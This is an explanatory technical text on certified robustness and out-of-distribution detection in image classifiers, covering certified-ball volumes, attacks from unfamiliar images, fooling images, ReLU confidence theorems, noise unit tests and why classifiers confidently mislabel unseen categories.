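For l-infinity, it is easier to work out how much of the space a ball fills. The space of all possible pictures is a cube with 3,072 dimensions and sides of length 1. A ball of radius 8/255 allows each value a range of at most 16/255, so its share of the cube is at most

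(16/255)^3072 ≈ 10^−3694.

In 3,072 dimensions, an l-2 ball of radius 1 has volume π^1536/1536!, which is less than 10^−3465. The cube of possible pictures has volume 1, so the ball fills less than 10^−3465 of it. The share is smaller if the centre picture has values near 0 or 1, because more of the ball then lies outside the cube. A billion such balls that never overlapped would fill less than 10^−3456 of the cube.

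These are also the chances that a random static image lands in the balls, so we can treat the event as impossible. A ball can still contain a huge number of images. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an l-infinity ball of 8 levels can contain 17^3072 different files, or about 10^3780, though that is only about 10^−3618 of all possible files. The files in the ball all look like slightly altered copies of the centre picture, not like typical static.

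Running the certifier on the static from the earlier example creates a new ball around it, but the certified accuracy on the test set is not evidence about that ball.

### Real photos fall outside too

The balls cover almost none of the cube's volume, so the certificates cover almost no uniformly random static. This doesn't settle whether they cover photos of an unfamiliar category, such as wolves. Cameras don't produce uniformly random pixels, and real photos occupy such a minute part of the cube that the balls could in principle cover that part well.

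A photo of a wolf would fall in the ball around a photo of a dog only if the two matched almost pixel for pixel, background included. An l-2 distance of 0.5 over 3,072 values corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) difference of 0.5/√3,072, or 0.009 per value. On the scale from 0 to 255, that is 2.3 levels of brightness, and for a radius of 1 it is 4.6. Two photos of the same dog can easily differ by more than this if the dog turns its head between them.

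Measurements on CIFAR-10 support this for l-infinity. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that the smallest distance between training pictures of different classes is 0.212, and between test and training pictures it is 0.220. The usual radius of 8/255 is 0.031, about a seventh of that. This is good for robustness, because a ball around a cat picture contains no training picture of a dog. For the same reason, the balls don't reach pictures of other things. The study compared only CIFAR-10's ten classes, but there is no obvious reason why a picture of a wolf would be seven times closer to a picture of a dog than any picture of a cat is.

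An ordinary new photo of a dog falls outside the test balls for the same reason the wolf does, so the proofs about the test pictures cover neither photo. The test results are still statistical evidence about new dog photos from the same source as the test pictures, but not about wolves.

A certificate gives other pictures inside its ball less protection than the centre. If a certificate at x has radius r, it guarantees only a radius of r − d around a picture at distance d from x. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) found in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, using handwritten digits, that robustness can fall quickly as pictures get further from those the network trained on.

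They took a network adversarially trained on MNIST, the standard set of white digits on black, at an l-infinity radius of 0.3. On ordinary test digits, their attack changed the label 9.7% of the time. Then they lightened the black background by a tenth of the full range and left the strokes white. The network still read 98.5% of the digits correctly, but the attack now succeeded 94% of the time. Because the lighter background reduces contrast, they also counted successes with a limit of 0.27, and the rate was still 82.5%.

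The lightened digit is 0.1 away from the original. A certificate of radius 0.3 around the original would have covered the lightened digit and any further change of up to 0.2, but the attack was allowed larger changes than that. Zhang and colleagues report very similar results for networks with provable training. A grey background is only a mild distribution shift, and the effects would probably be larger for pictures that are not digits.

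### Attacking robust networks from unfamiliar pictures

Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) ran that experiment in *Better the Devil you Know*, starting their attacks from OOD pictures instead of test pictures. For a network that reads digits, for example, these included ImageNet photos, photos from the internet and 10,000 images of Gaussian noise, whose pixel values come from a bell curve.

Every label is wrong for such pictures, so the researchers could not count a wrong label as success. Instead, they gave each attack a target class, chosen at random from all the network's classes except the one it already gave the picture. They then searched within a fixed l-infinity distance of the starting picture for one that the network put in the target class. They recorded how often the search succeeded and ran the same attack from ordinary test pictures for comparison.

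They tested four networks trained for robustness on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Two used adversarial training and two used provable training, which calculates an upper bound on the loss anywhere in the ball around each training image and adjusts the network to lower that bound.

| Training set and method | Largest change allowed | From own test pictures | From ImageNet photos | From Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
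| MNIST, adversarial | 0.3 | 1.5% | 97.2% | 100% |
| MNIST, provable | 0.1 | 0.6% | 72.1% | 79.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 8/255 | 22.9% | 44.9% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10, provable | 8/255 | 15.1% | 23.4% | 29.1% |

The provably trained MNIST network gives the clearest evidence, because the attack used the same radius as the training. An attacker could almost never move a digit to a chosen class, but could move nearly three-quarters of the ImageNet photos. In those successful attacks on photos, the network's average confidence in the chosen class was 97%. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 52% on unmodified noise and 86% on noise that the attack had moved to the chosen class.

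Every certificate at a digit remained valid. Provable training lowers an average over training digits, and the published error limit is an average over test digits, so neither covers ImageNet photos. The network had no certificates at those photos, and for at least 72.1% of them no sound method could have issued one at radius 0.1, because a picture that the network labelled differently lay within that distance. If the operator had run the certifier on each photo as it came in, the certifier would have failed at that radius for all of these. A missing certificate can therefore be a useful warning, but it would not have alerted the operator to the wolf, which had a radius of 0.53.

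Which label a digit reader gives a photo of a ship matters if the label triggers something, even though "3" and "7" are both meaningless. Sehwag and colleagues also printed signs that were not traffic signs, altered with no limit on the size of the change, and a traffic-sign classifier classified them as the chosen traffic sign in 95.2% of cases. An attacker who can do this does not need to tamper with a real traffic sign.

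The study has clear limits. The MNIST networks had only four layers. The provably trained CIFAR-10 network classified just 66.2% of ordinary test pictures correctly. The researchers trained it at a radius of 2/255, because training at 8/255 gave only 27.1% accuracy, but they attacked it at 8/255. For this network the rate only doubled, from 15.1% to 29.1%, and they suggest that its poor accuracy may be the reason. We can therefore infer little from its result about today's certified networks, which are far more accurate.

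Attack success also depended heavily on the target class. When the target was the class the network considered least likely, attacks starting from noise on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network succeeded 7.1% of the time instead of 87.9%. The two rates are compatible if the attack could reach eight of the nine possible targets about 98% of the time and the ninth only rarely. Attacks starting from the network's own test pictures reached the least likely class 5.1% of the time, so the gap between noise and test pictures nearly disappeared. On the provably trained MNIST network, attacks from noise never reached the least likely class, but attacks from ImageNet photos did in 33.6% of cases.

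Some OOD pictures are harder to manipulate than in-distribution ones. Attacks on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network succeeded 5.1% of the time when they started from MNIST digits, compared with 22.9% when they started from CIFAR-10 test pictures. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the digits' simple structure is responsible but did not test this.

Later experiments on adversarially trained networks support this. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, measured how well confidence separates CIFAR-10 pictures from OOD pictures, then altered each OOD picture, within an l-2 distance of 1.0, to make the network as confident as possible. For a network adversarially trained at radius 0.5, the AUROC fell from 88.9% to 57.4%, little better than guessing. For one trained at radius 0.25, it fell from 92.7% to 42.0%. An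 ordinary network's AUROC fell to 1.6%, so adversarial training on familiar pictures gives some protection around unfamiliar ones.

Part of the fall comes from the size of the alteration, which was two to four times the training radius. The same two networks labelled only 38.2% and 20.8% of ordinary test pictures correctly under attack at that distance. But when Augustin and colleagues extended adversarial training to a collection of OOD pictures, the AUROC under attack was about 84%, even though the training radius on CIFAR-10 pictures was unchanged. The fall therefore comes mainly from the lack of adversarial training on OOD pictures.

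*A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (Song, Sehwag and colleagues, 2020) revisited the question with a CIFAR-10 classifier that could also refuse inputs. With one detector, attacks made from ImageNet photos avoided refusal and were assigned the attacker's chosen class every time after ordinary training, and 20% of the time after adversarial training. Neither follow-up attacked a provably trained network, so the MNIST result still comes from only one small network.

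Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) make use of the weakness in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They observe that small alterations reduce a network's confidence more on OOD pictures than on familiar ones, so they search near each picture for the lowest confidence and use that as the detector's score. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, this lowered FPR95 for near-OOD pictures by more than 10% compared with the best earlier methods.

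## Testing a classifier on noise

Sehwag and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 52% on unaltered Gaussian noise. An even split would have given each of the ten classes 10%. The training set contained no noise, so this confidence is a side effect of what the network learned from photos.

Developers can measure the side effect easily, because a few lines of code produce as many noise images as a test needs and nobody has to check them by hand. But the result depends heavily on the kind of noise, and on whether the tester draws images at random or searches for the ones that the classifier labels with the highest confidence.

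### Fooling images and random noise

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm to search for images that a classifier labels with high confidence. The algorithm makes random changes to a population of images and keeps, for each class, the image with the highest confidence so far. Nguyen et al. called the results fooling images. A person sees only static or abstract patterns in them.

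The algorithm produced two kinds of image. For one, it changed each pixel value independently, which gave static. For the other, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which gave regular patterns such as stripes and repeated shapes. With a handwritten-digit classifier, both kinds reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. With AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, the patterns reached a median of 88.11% across the thousand classes after 5,000 generations. The static reached a median of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, but for 45 classes the algorithm found static that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence.

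Some of the patterns had a recognisable feature of their class. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the algorithm only had to produce features that distinguish one class from the others, not a whole object.

They also retrained the networks with the fooling images as an extra class. After 15 rounds of this, the algorithm still found new images that the digit network classified with 99.99% confidence. For the ImageNet network, one round cut the median confidence on new patterns from 88.1% to 11.7%. They suspect that a network can learn to tell artificial patterns from photos more easily than from handwritten digits.

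Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested networks on random noise instead of searching for inputs. On Gaussian noise, their digit network had an average confidence of 91%, and their CIFAR-10 network had 77%. Confidence still separated the noise from ordinary test pictures, with an AUROC of 90% for digits and 97% for CIFAR-10, because the networks were usually even more confident on ordinary pictures.

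A CIFAR-100 network also had an average confidence of 77% on Gaussian noise, but its AUROC was only 88%, probably because it was less confident on its own test images. A developer therefore can't judge from the average alone whether a confidence threshold would keep noise out.

Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the high averages to the exponential in the softmax formula, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between shares. If nine of ten logits are equal and the tenth is 3 higher, the largest share is e³/(e³ + 9), or 69%. If the tenth is 5 higher, the largest share is 94%.

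### Why confidence grows away from the data

A classifier divides the whole space of pictures among its classes, so most of each class's region contains no training pictures. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a fooling image lies inside such a region, far from the boundary with any other class and from every training picture.

The simplest example has a single number x as its input instead of a picture. Suppose that all the training examples lie between −1 and 1, with cats below zero and dogs above. The network has learned the logits x for dog and −x for cat, so the gap between them is 2x and the dog's share is

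1 / (1 + e^(−2x)).

The network's confidence is 0.88 at x = 1, the edge of the training data, and 0.99995 at x = 5, far from any example. Confidence is higher at 5 only because the network extends the trend that separated cats from dogs near zero.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the same thing happens in real networks built from ReLUs. Theorem 3.1 concerns a picture x with every pixel value multiplied by a number α. As α grows, αx moves away from the origin (the all-black image) along the ray through x. The proof has five steps.

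1. Each ReLU is either "on" and passes its input through, or "off" and outputs zero. For a fixed pattern of on and off, the network only multiplies and adds, so each logit is an affine function of the picture: logit i = vᵢ·x + aᵢ, where vᵢ holds one weight per pixel value and aᵢ is a constant.
2. A network with N ReLUs has at most 2^N such patterns. The space of inputs therefore splits into finitely many regions, with one set of affine formulas in each.
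3. Every region is convex, which means that a straight line cannot leave it and come back. The ray crosses finitely many regions, each at most once, so beyond some α it stays in one region for good.
4. In that last region, the gap between the logits of classes k and j is α(vₖ − vⱼ)·x + (aₖ − aⱼ). The class with the largest v·x pulls away from every other class, by an amount that grows in proportion to α.
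5. Confidence equals 1/(1 + the sum of e^(−gap) over the other classes). As all the gaps grow without limit, the sum goes to zero and confidence goes to 1.

The argument fails if two classes have identical weights v in the last region, because the gap between their scores then stays constant. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine this happening in a normally trained network. The argument also fails in directions where the two largest values of v·x are equal, but a randomly chosen direction has zero probability of being one of these.

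The proof does not use the training data. The data matter only because they lie within a limited distance of the origin, so a large enough α always moves the input away from them. The starting picture can be a dog, a wolf or static, and the theorem does not specify which class the classifier will choose.

The result covers networks with convolutional layers, residual connections and max or average pooling, all of which keep the logits piecewise affine. It does not cover vision transformers, because their attention layers are not piecewise affine. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to make a classifier less confident, only slows the growth in confidence. With a constant of 10, the one-dimensional classifier reaches a confidence of 0.99995 at x = 50 instead of x = 5. Confidence provably falls far from the data in some other architectures, but not in a standard ReLU network.

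### The certified radius grows too

In the one-dimensional example, the label changes only at x = 0, so the largest valid certified radius at a positive x is x. The Lipschitz formula gives the same answer. The pair of logits (x, −x) moves by √2 for each unit of input, so L = √2 and the radius is 2x/(√2 × √2) = x. The radius is therefore 1 at x = 1, the edge of the data, and 5 at x = 5, where no training example supports the label.

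Theorem 4.1 of *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance* (Franco, Lorenz et al.) extends this to ReLU networks. If the whole ball around αx lies inside the ray's last region, the same affine formulas apply throughout the ball. For a large enough α, the top logit then remains the largest at every point in the ball, so the certificate holds.

The condition on the ball does not always hold, because a ray can run parallel to an edge of its last region and never get further from it. For almost every direction, however, the ray moves steadily away from all the edges, so larger and larger balls fit inside the region. Franco and colleagues computed the certified l-infinity radius for one input at increasing α and found that it grew linearly.

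Randomized smoothing behaves the same way up to its sampling limit. With noise σ = 0.5 in the one-dimensional example, 97.7% of the votes at x = 1 are for dog, and the formula gives a radius of 1. At x = 5, the boundary is 10σ away, so almost every vote is for dog. With 100,000 samples, the certified radius there reaches its maximum of 3.8σ, or 1.9.

Franco and colleagues then tested whether certificates can separate familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. They ran a verifier on the first 1,000 pictures of each test set over a range of l-infinity radii, and used the radius as the score for an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector.

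The most striking result came from a German traffic sign classifier trained with outlier exposure, which trains a network to give low confidence on a collection of outside images. When the certified radius was used to distinguish traffic signs from CIFAR-10 pictures of animals and vehicles, its AUROC was 18.9%. The verifier certified more of the CIFAR-10 pictures than of the traffic signs, so accepting only certified pictures would have favoured the wrong ones. The same network's softmax confidence had an AUROC of 97.9%.

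Confidence and radius can move in opposite directions because the slope of a real network varies from place to place. They rose together in the earlier cat-and-dog example because it used one Lipschitz constant for every picture. A gap of 0.2 between two logits gives only 55% confidence, but if the logits barely change nearby (a local constant of 0.1), the radius is 0.2/(√2 × 0.1), or 1.4. A gap of 5 gives 99% confidence, but with a local constant of 20 the radius is only 0.18. Franco and colleagues suggest that outlier exposure made the network's response steadier on outside pictures and more irregular on traffic signs.

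In three traffic-sign networks with robust training, both the radius and confidence were poor at separating traffic signs from CIFAR-10 images, with AUROCs of 55–60% for the radius and 58–62% for confidence. On handwritten digits, the radius sometimes did better than confidence. In a convolutional network with smoothing-style training, it separated digits from letters with an AUROC of 84.8%, against 73.5% for confidence. A developer therefore cannot assume in advance whether the radius will be useful as a warning.

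Certificates were more useful for catching ordinary mistakes on familiar pictures. Franco and colleagues trained small networks on ten classes of traffic signs and accepted a label only if it had a certificate at a small radius. In their example, this requirement reduced accepted wrong labels from about 8% to 2% of test pictures, and accepted right labels from about 90% to 80%. It removed a larger proportion of the wrong labels than of the right ones, probably because ordinary mistakes tend to lie near a boundary between classes, where radii are small.

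This filter also works less well when the images are rotated or rescaled. For the adversarially trained network, the radius separated correct labels from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 87.7% on ordinary signs, 77.2% on signs rotated by up to 30 degrees, and 54.4% on rescaled signs.

### Valid images cannot go far enough

Both theorems need α to grow without limit, but an image's pixel values cannot exceed 1. In a 32 by 32 colour image of uniform static, the largest of the 3,072 values is almost always above 0.99, so multiplying the image by 1.02 almost always takes it outside the cube of valid images.

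Neither theorem therefore shows how a network behaves on images that a camera can produce or a file can store. A ReLU network could have low confidence on every kind of static inside the cube and high confidence only outside it. Its certified radii on static could also be small. Hein and colleagues state this limit, as do Franco and colleagues, who describe the large scale factors in their radius experiment as unlikely in practice.

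To measure how far outside the cube they had to go, Hein and colleagues multiplied 10,000 images of uniform noise by increasing values of α until a normally trained network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers.

They then cut every value above 1 back to 1, which made the images valid again. The CIFAR-10 network was more than 95% confident on 99.9% of them, and the digit network on 98.7%. These images no longer look like the original static, because at α = 8.1 every value above 0.12 becomes 1, leaving a mostly white image with scattered darker or coloured specks. The theorem does not guarantee high confidence on such images. The experiment found it in these networks, but a different network might behave differently and would have to be tested.

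### How to run the test

Testing a classifier on one kind of noise is not enough. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) published recipes for 17 "unit tests", which are sets of synthetic images that any good OOD detector should reject. Several recipes come from earlier papers, including papers by Hendrycks and Gimpel and by Hein and colleagues. The main types are as follows.

| Type of image | How to make it | What it checks |
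|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | Draw every value at random between 0 and 1 | Fine static |
| Gaussian noise | Draw every value from a bell curve around 0.5, with a strength from 0.05 to 0.5 | Faint and strong static |
| Two-valued noise | Set every value to 0 or 1 with equal probability | Static with the greatest contrast |
| Permuted pixels | Take a real photo and move its pixels to random positions | Familiar colours without any shapes |
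| Smoothed noise | Blur uniform noise, then stretch the values to run from 0 to 1 again | Broad, cloudy shapes |
| Smoothed permuted pixels | Blur a photo with permuted pixels | Cloudy shapes in familiar colours |
| Plain colours | Give every pixel the same colour, including black, white and grey | A covered lens or broken camera |
| Stripes | Divide the image into 3 to 20 bands of random colours | Sharp edges without objects |

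Smoothed noise matters because independent pixel noise consists mostly of fine detail, while photos have large areas of similar colour. The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, which also reduces contrast. A Gaussian blur with a width of 2 pixels cuts the spread of uniform noise by a factor of about seven, leaving the image close to plain grey, so the recipe stretches the values afterwards.

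Resizing can cause the same problem by accident. If a program shrinks a large image of static by averaging 10-by-10-pixel blocks, the typical deviation from mid-grey falls from 0.29 to 0.03, and the classifier receives an almost uniform grey image. Testers should therefore check the images that reach the network after resizing and cropping. Bitterwolf and colleagues matched the sizes and file formats of their test images to those of real ImageNet photos. For a smoothed classifier, the test must run the whole voting procedure, not just the base classifier.

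Before looking at any noise, the tester should set the confidence threshold on ordinary test pictures, usually so that 95% of them pass. For each noise image, the tester records the label, the confidence and, if the classifier issues certificates, the certified radius. The tester then uses these records to calculate the average confidence, the AUROC and the FPR95. A second AUROC, computed from the certified radii as Franco and colleagues did, shows whether noise tends to get larger certificates than real pictures.

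Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest that a detector fails a unit test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. They advise reporting the number of failures instead of an overall average, which can hide a serious fault. A detector that accepts every all-black image and rejects everything in the other 16 tests has an average acceptance rate of only 5.9%, but the system would still give a label whenever something covered the lens.

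Each test uses 400 random images. If a detector accepts none of them, its true acceptance rate for images generated the same way is below about 0.75%, with 95% confidence. This limit does not apply to images generated in other ways, and the detector could still accept some images generated in the same way.

To look for the worst case, the tester starts from a noise image and searches nearby images for the one that the classifier labels with the highest confidence. The method is the same as in an ordinary attack, except that the search tries to raise confidence instead of changing a correct label. Hein and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.3, nearly ten times the usual 8/255, and took 200 steps. Such a large change would spoil a photo, but noise has no content to preserve. The tester should still check the altered images for recognisable objects. The images that Hein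 and colleagues produced still looked like noise.

### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues used this test to compare three ways of training a CIFAR-10 network. The first was ordinary training. The second, which they call CEDA, adds noise images to the training set and penalises confidence on them:

loss = average loss on training pictures + λ × average of log c(z) over noise images z,

where c(z) is the network's confidence on z. With λ = 1, half of each training batch was noise. Half of the noise images began as uniform noise and half as training pictures with permuted pixels, and the researchers smoothed and stretched all of them.

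The third method, ACET, applies adversarial training around noise. For each noise image z, it searches within an l-infinity distance of 0.3 for the image on which the network is most confident, and penalises confidence on that image instead of on z. All three networks had similar error rates on ordinary test images (8.4–8.9%). The table gives their average confidence on several kinds of image.

| Images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
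|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test pictures | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| CIFAR-100 pictures | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |

The CEDA network's confidence on random noise was 0.100, the lowest possible with ten classes, which means it gave each class the same probability. Confidence separated the noise from CIFAR-10 pictures with an AUROC of 100%, compared with 82.7% after ordinary training. But the search found images near the noise on which the network's average confidence was 0.985, and for these images the AUROC fell to 3.2%. A developer who tested only random noise would have missed this failure.

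ACET kept confidence at 0.112 on the altered noise, with an AUROC of 99.9%. The search at test time took five times as many steps as the one in training, which makes the result more convincing, but it doesn't prove that a stronger attack would fail. On handwritten digits, the extra search in training was unnecessary, since CEDA, which trains without it, held the average confidence on altered noise to 0.102.

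The test noise was generated the same way as the training noise, so the perfect scores do not show how these networks would respond to stripes or plain black images. If a developer trains on noise, the test should include types of noise that were not in the training data.

Neither method changed the network's confidence on CIFAR-100 pictures, which was 0.764 after both ordinary training and ACET. Most of these pictures show animals, plants and objects from unfamiliar categories, so they are a better guide than noise to how a classifier would treat a wolf. Confidence on house numbers did fall sharply. Hein and colleagues observe that the methods help less when the unfamiliar pictures are structured like the training pictures.

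ACET also lowered the average confidence on adversarially altered CIFAR-10 test pictures from 1.000 to 0.633. But the AUROC was only 51.2%, so a confidence threshold would have been almost useless for separating these pictures from ordinary ones.

Theorem 3.1 still applies after ACET, because the network still consists of ReLUs. The median scale factor that produced 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10, but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. When the researchers clipped the scaled images to valid pixel values, the CIFAR-10 network was more than 95% confident on 3.4% of them, down from 99.9%. For the house-number network, the figure was still 50.2%.

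### Larger and newer networks

Most of these experiments used small images and small networks. Bitterwolf and colleagues ran their unit tests on 26 ImageNet classifiers, including vision transformers and modern convolutional networks. The results below use softmax confidence as the detector and come from networks pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Unit tests failed (of 17) | Acceptance rate in the worst test |
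|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-384 (transformer) | 86.0% | 0 | 4.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | 86.3% | 1 | 13.5% |
| DeiT3-B-384 (transformer) | 86.7% | 8 | 72.8% |
| BiT-m (convolutional) | 82.3% | 11 | 93.0% |

The most accurate of the four networks failed eight tests, so accuracy on ordinary photos does not predict how a network will handle synthetic images. Both transformers have the same basic design, which suggests that the details of training matter a lot.

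No single type of noise would have revealed all the weaknesses found in BiT-m and ConvNeXt-B. BiT-m accepted 93.0% of the photos with permuted and smoothed pixels and 81.0% of those with permuted pixels alone, but only about half of the images of uniform or Gaussian noise. It rejected every black, white or grey image. ConvNeXt-B had trouble only with horizontal stripes, and a version trained only on the standard thousand classes accepted 60.5% of the striped images.

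The choice of score matters as much as the choice of network. ConvNeXt-B accepted every all-black image when the score was based on distances between a picture's internal features and those of the training classes, but accepted none when the score was plain confidence. Bitterwolf and colleagues found such failures especially often in the detectors that did best on natural photos. A developer who replaces confidence with a more elaborate score should therefore repeat the noise test.

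Someone who searches for bad images can still fool a classifier that has passed the unit tests. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the fooling-image experiments on AlexNet and two later designs, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. When they searched for images of static with the original number of queries per class, the median confidence was 26% for AlexNet, 29% for ResNet-50 and 95% for the transformer. With about six times as many queries, it was over 99% for AlexNet and the transformer and 80% for ResNet-50.

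The transformer tested with the search has the same design as the one that passed all 17 unit tests but was trained differently, so the two results are not directly comparable. They are compatible, though, because random static may almost never receive high confidence even if a search that starts from static can nearly always find an image that does. The unit tests better show how a classifier will handle accidents such as a broken camera, but the developer also needs the search if outsiders can choose the classifier's inputs.

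Gupta and colleagues also searched for fooling images that were almost entirely black. For ResNet-50, they reached a median confidence of 98% after changing 1.25% of the image. *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits* (2025) also reports synthetic images far from the training data that still receive confident labels.

Retraining ResNet-50 with fooling images as an extra class worked well against the same kind of search, and the median confidence for static fell from 80% to 3%. But the search for nearly black images still reached over 99% confidence, using three times as many queries as before. Retraining did not protect the transformer against either search. As with CEDA, a good result on one kind of synthetic image did not carry over to another, so a developer who retrains a classifier after a failed test needs to check it with a different search or a new type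 of noise.

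## Testing a classifier on unfamiliar categories

Training on noise barely changed how confident Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was on CIFAR-100 pictures, so unfamiliar categories need to be tested separately. A photo of a wolf, for example, shows fur, legs and natural light, like thousands of training photos, and differs from a photo of a dog in only a few details.

### A classifier learns what separates its own classes

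Suppose that two measurements describe every animal. The first, m, is muzzle length. The second, w, combines traits that distinguish wolves from dogs, such as longer legs and a narrower chest. On some scale, cats average −1 for m and dogs average 1, while both average 0 for w. Individual animals vary around these averages in a bell curve, independently in m and w, with a standard deviation of 1. If the training set has as many cats as dogs, the classifier with the lowest possible loss has this gap between its dog and cat logits:

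gap = 2m.

The formula leaves out w because cats and dogs don't differ in it. Giving w any weight would only add random variation to the gap and cause extra mistakes. An average dog gets a gap of 2, or 88% confidence. Suppose the average wolf has m = 2 and w = 3. Its w is three standard deviations from the average dog's, which is strong evidence that it isn't a dog. But the classifier uses only m, so it labels the wolf "dog" with 98% confidence.

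Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, prove a general version of this for linear classifiers, which compute each logit as a weighted sum of the inputs. They write μ for the average, or centre, of each class. The "semantic difference space" S contains every direction that one can make by combining the differences between centres:

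S = span(μ₁ − μ₂, μ₂ − μ₃, …, μₖ₋₁ − μₖ).

Once training has converged, changes to the input outside S no longer affect the output. If the centres for wolves and dogs differ only outside S, the classifier's outputs for the two groups have the same distribution, and a detector that uses those outputs does no better than chance. With k classes, S has at most k − 1 dimensions, so a linear cat-and-dog classifier responds to a single direction, while one with ImageNet's thousand classes can respond to up to 999.

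Finer labels should therefore make more unfamiliar categories detectable. Many ImageNet classes are dog breeds, so Long and colleagues consider an unseen breed a fair test for an ImageNet classifier, but not for a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has a single "dog" class. In their experiments, the choice of familiar and unfamiliar categories affected the results more than the choice of detector.

They extend the argument to nonlinear models by proving that the response to an irrelevant feature shrinks to zero as the training loss does. The proof assumes that features vary independently in the training data, and it covers only values that appear there. If no cat or dog in the training data has a w near 3, the proof does not establish how a network responds to such a value. Training gives no reason to expect low confidence on a wolf, but it does not force high confidence, so a developer has to measure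 the confidence.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, ran two small experiments that show the missing feature in real networks. In one, they trained a network to distinguish cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It confidently labelled many of the dogs "truck", and its confidence on dogs was nearly identical to its confidence on real trucks.

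They trained the other network, a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10's aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs and tried to detect them as unfamiliar from the network's features, the numbers in the last layer before the logits. They scored each picture by its Mahalanobis distance, which is how far its features are from the average features of the nearest class, allowing for how much the features normally vary in each direction. The AUROC was 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, because the network had only needed to separate cats from vehicles.

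A classifier can confidently mislabel an unfamiliar object because it shares a few traits with a familiar one, even if the two differ overall. *Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection*, the version of the argument published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that labels an aeroplane "dog".

### Robust training does not supply the missing feature

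Adversarial training and certified training both account for altered versions of each training picture, but they keep the same labels. An altered picture of a dog is still labelled "dog", and the training set still contains no wolves. The network learns to separate cats from dogs even when the pictures are slightly altered, but learning what distinguishes dogs from wolves would not reduce its training loss.

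In the two-measurement example, robust training even discourages the classifier from using w. Suppose the gap is a × m + b × w, and an attacker can change the two measurements by an l-2 distance of r. The attacker can then shrink the gap by r√(a² + b²). Any nonzero weight b on w makes the classifier easier to attack without helping it tell cats from dogs.

Most experiments suggest that adversarial training makes unfamiliar categories harder to detect. Song and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 networks with and without adversarial training on unaltered photos from outside the CIFAR-10 categories. They measured FPR95, the share of unfamiliar photos a detector accepts when it is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. For ImageNet photos, adversarial training raised it from 24.7% to 72.8% with ODIN, a detector based on confidence, and from 7.3% to 46.0% with a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance.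 On a set of internet photos, however, the Mahalanobis detector accepted about three-quarters with or without adversarial training. When the researchers plotted the networks' features, CIFAR-10 pictures were clearly separate from the others after ordinary training but overlapped with them considerably after adversarial training.

*RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark of robust classifiers, also reports worse OOD detection for networks trained against l-infinity attacks. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) tested eight adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks and found little change in OOD detection when the training allowed only small alterations. But with an l-2 limit of 1 on the alterations, the detection error for plain confidence was 15.32% worse than for an ordinary network.

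Some evidence points the other way. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* cites research in which adversarial training made features follow image content more closely, and a one-class method in which robustness helped detect new kinds of sample. But the direct comparisons above used ordinary multi-class classifiers, the kind that someone with a robust classifier would have. They tested adversarial rather than certified training, so the size of the effect may differ for a certified classifier.

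### Doubt about which label applies

A low confidence can mean that the classifier can't decide between "cat" and "dog", which is different from doubting that the picture shows either. Probability theory separates the two. Let "listed" mean that the picture x shows something from the list of classes. Then

p(dog | x) = p(dog | x, listed) × p(listed | x).

Softmax estimates the first factor on the right, the probability of "dog" given that one of the classes applies. For a wolf, that factor might be 95%, while the second factor is close to zero. For a blurry photo that could be a cat or a dog, the first factor might be 50% and the second close to one. A confidence threshold of 90% would accept the wolf as a dog and reject the blurry photo.

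Li, Lu and colleagues argue that detectors based on logits confuse label uncertainty, which is doubt about which label to give an image, with OOD (out-of-distribution) uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the image comes from the same source as the training data. Many ImageNet photos show objects from several classes, so a classifier has good reason to be unsure which label to give them, even though they come from the same source as its training data. The AUROC for separating such photos from pictures of unfamiliar categories was only about 60%.

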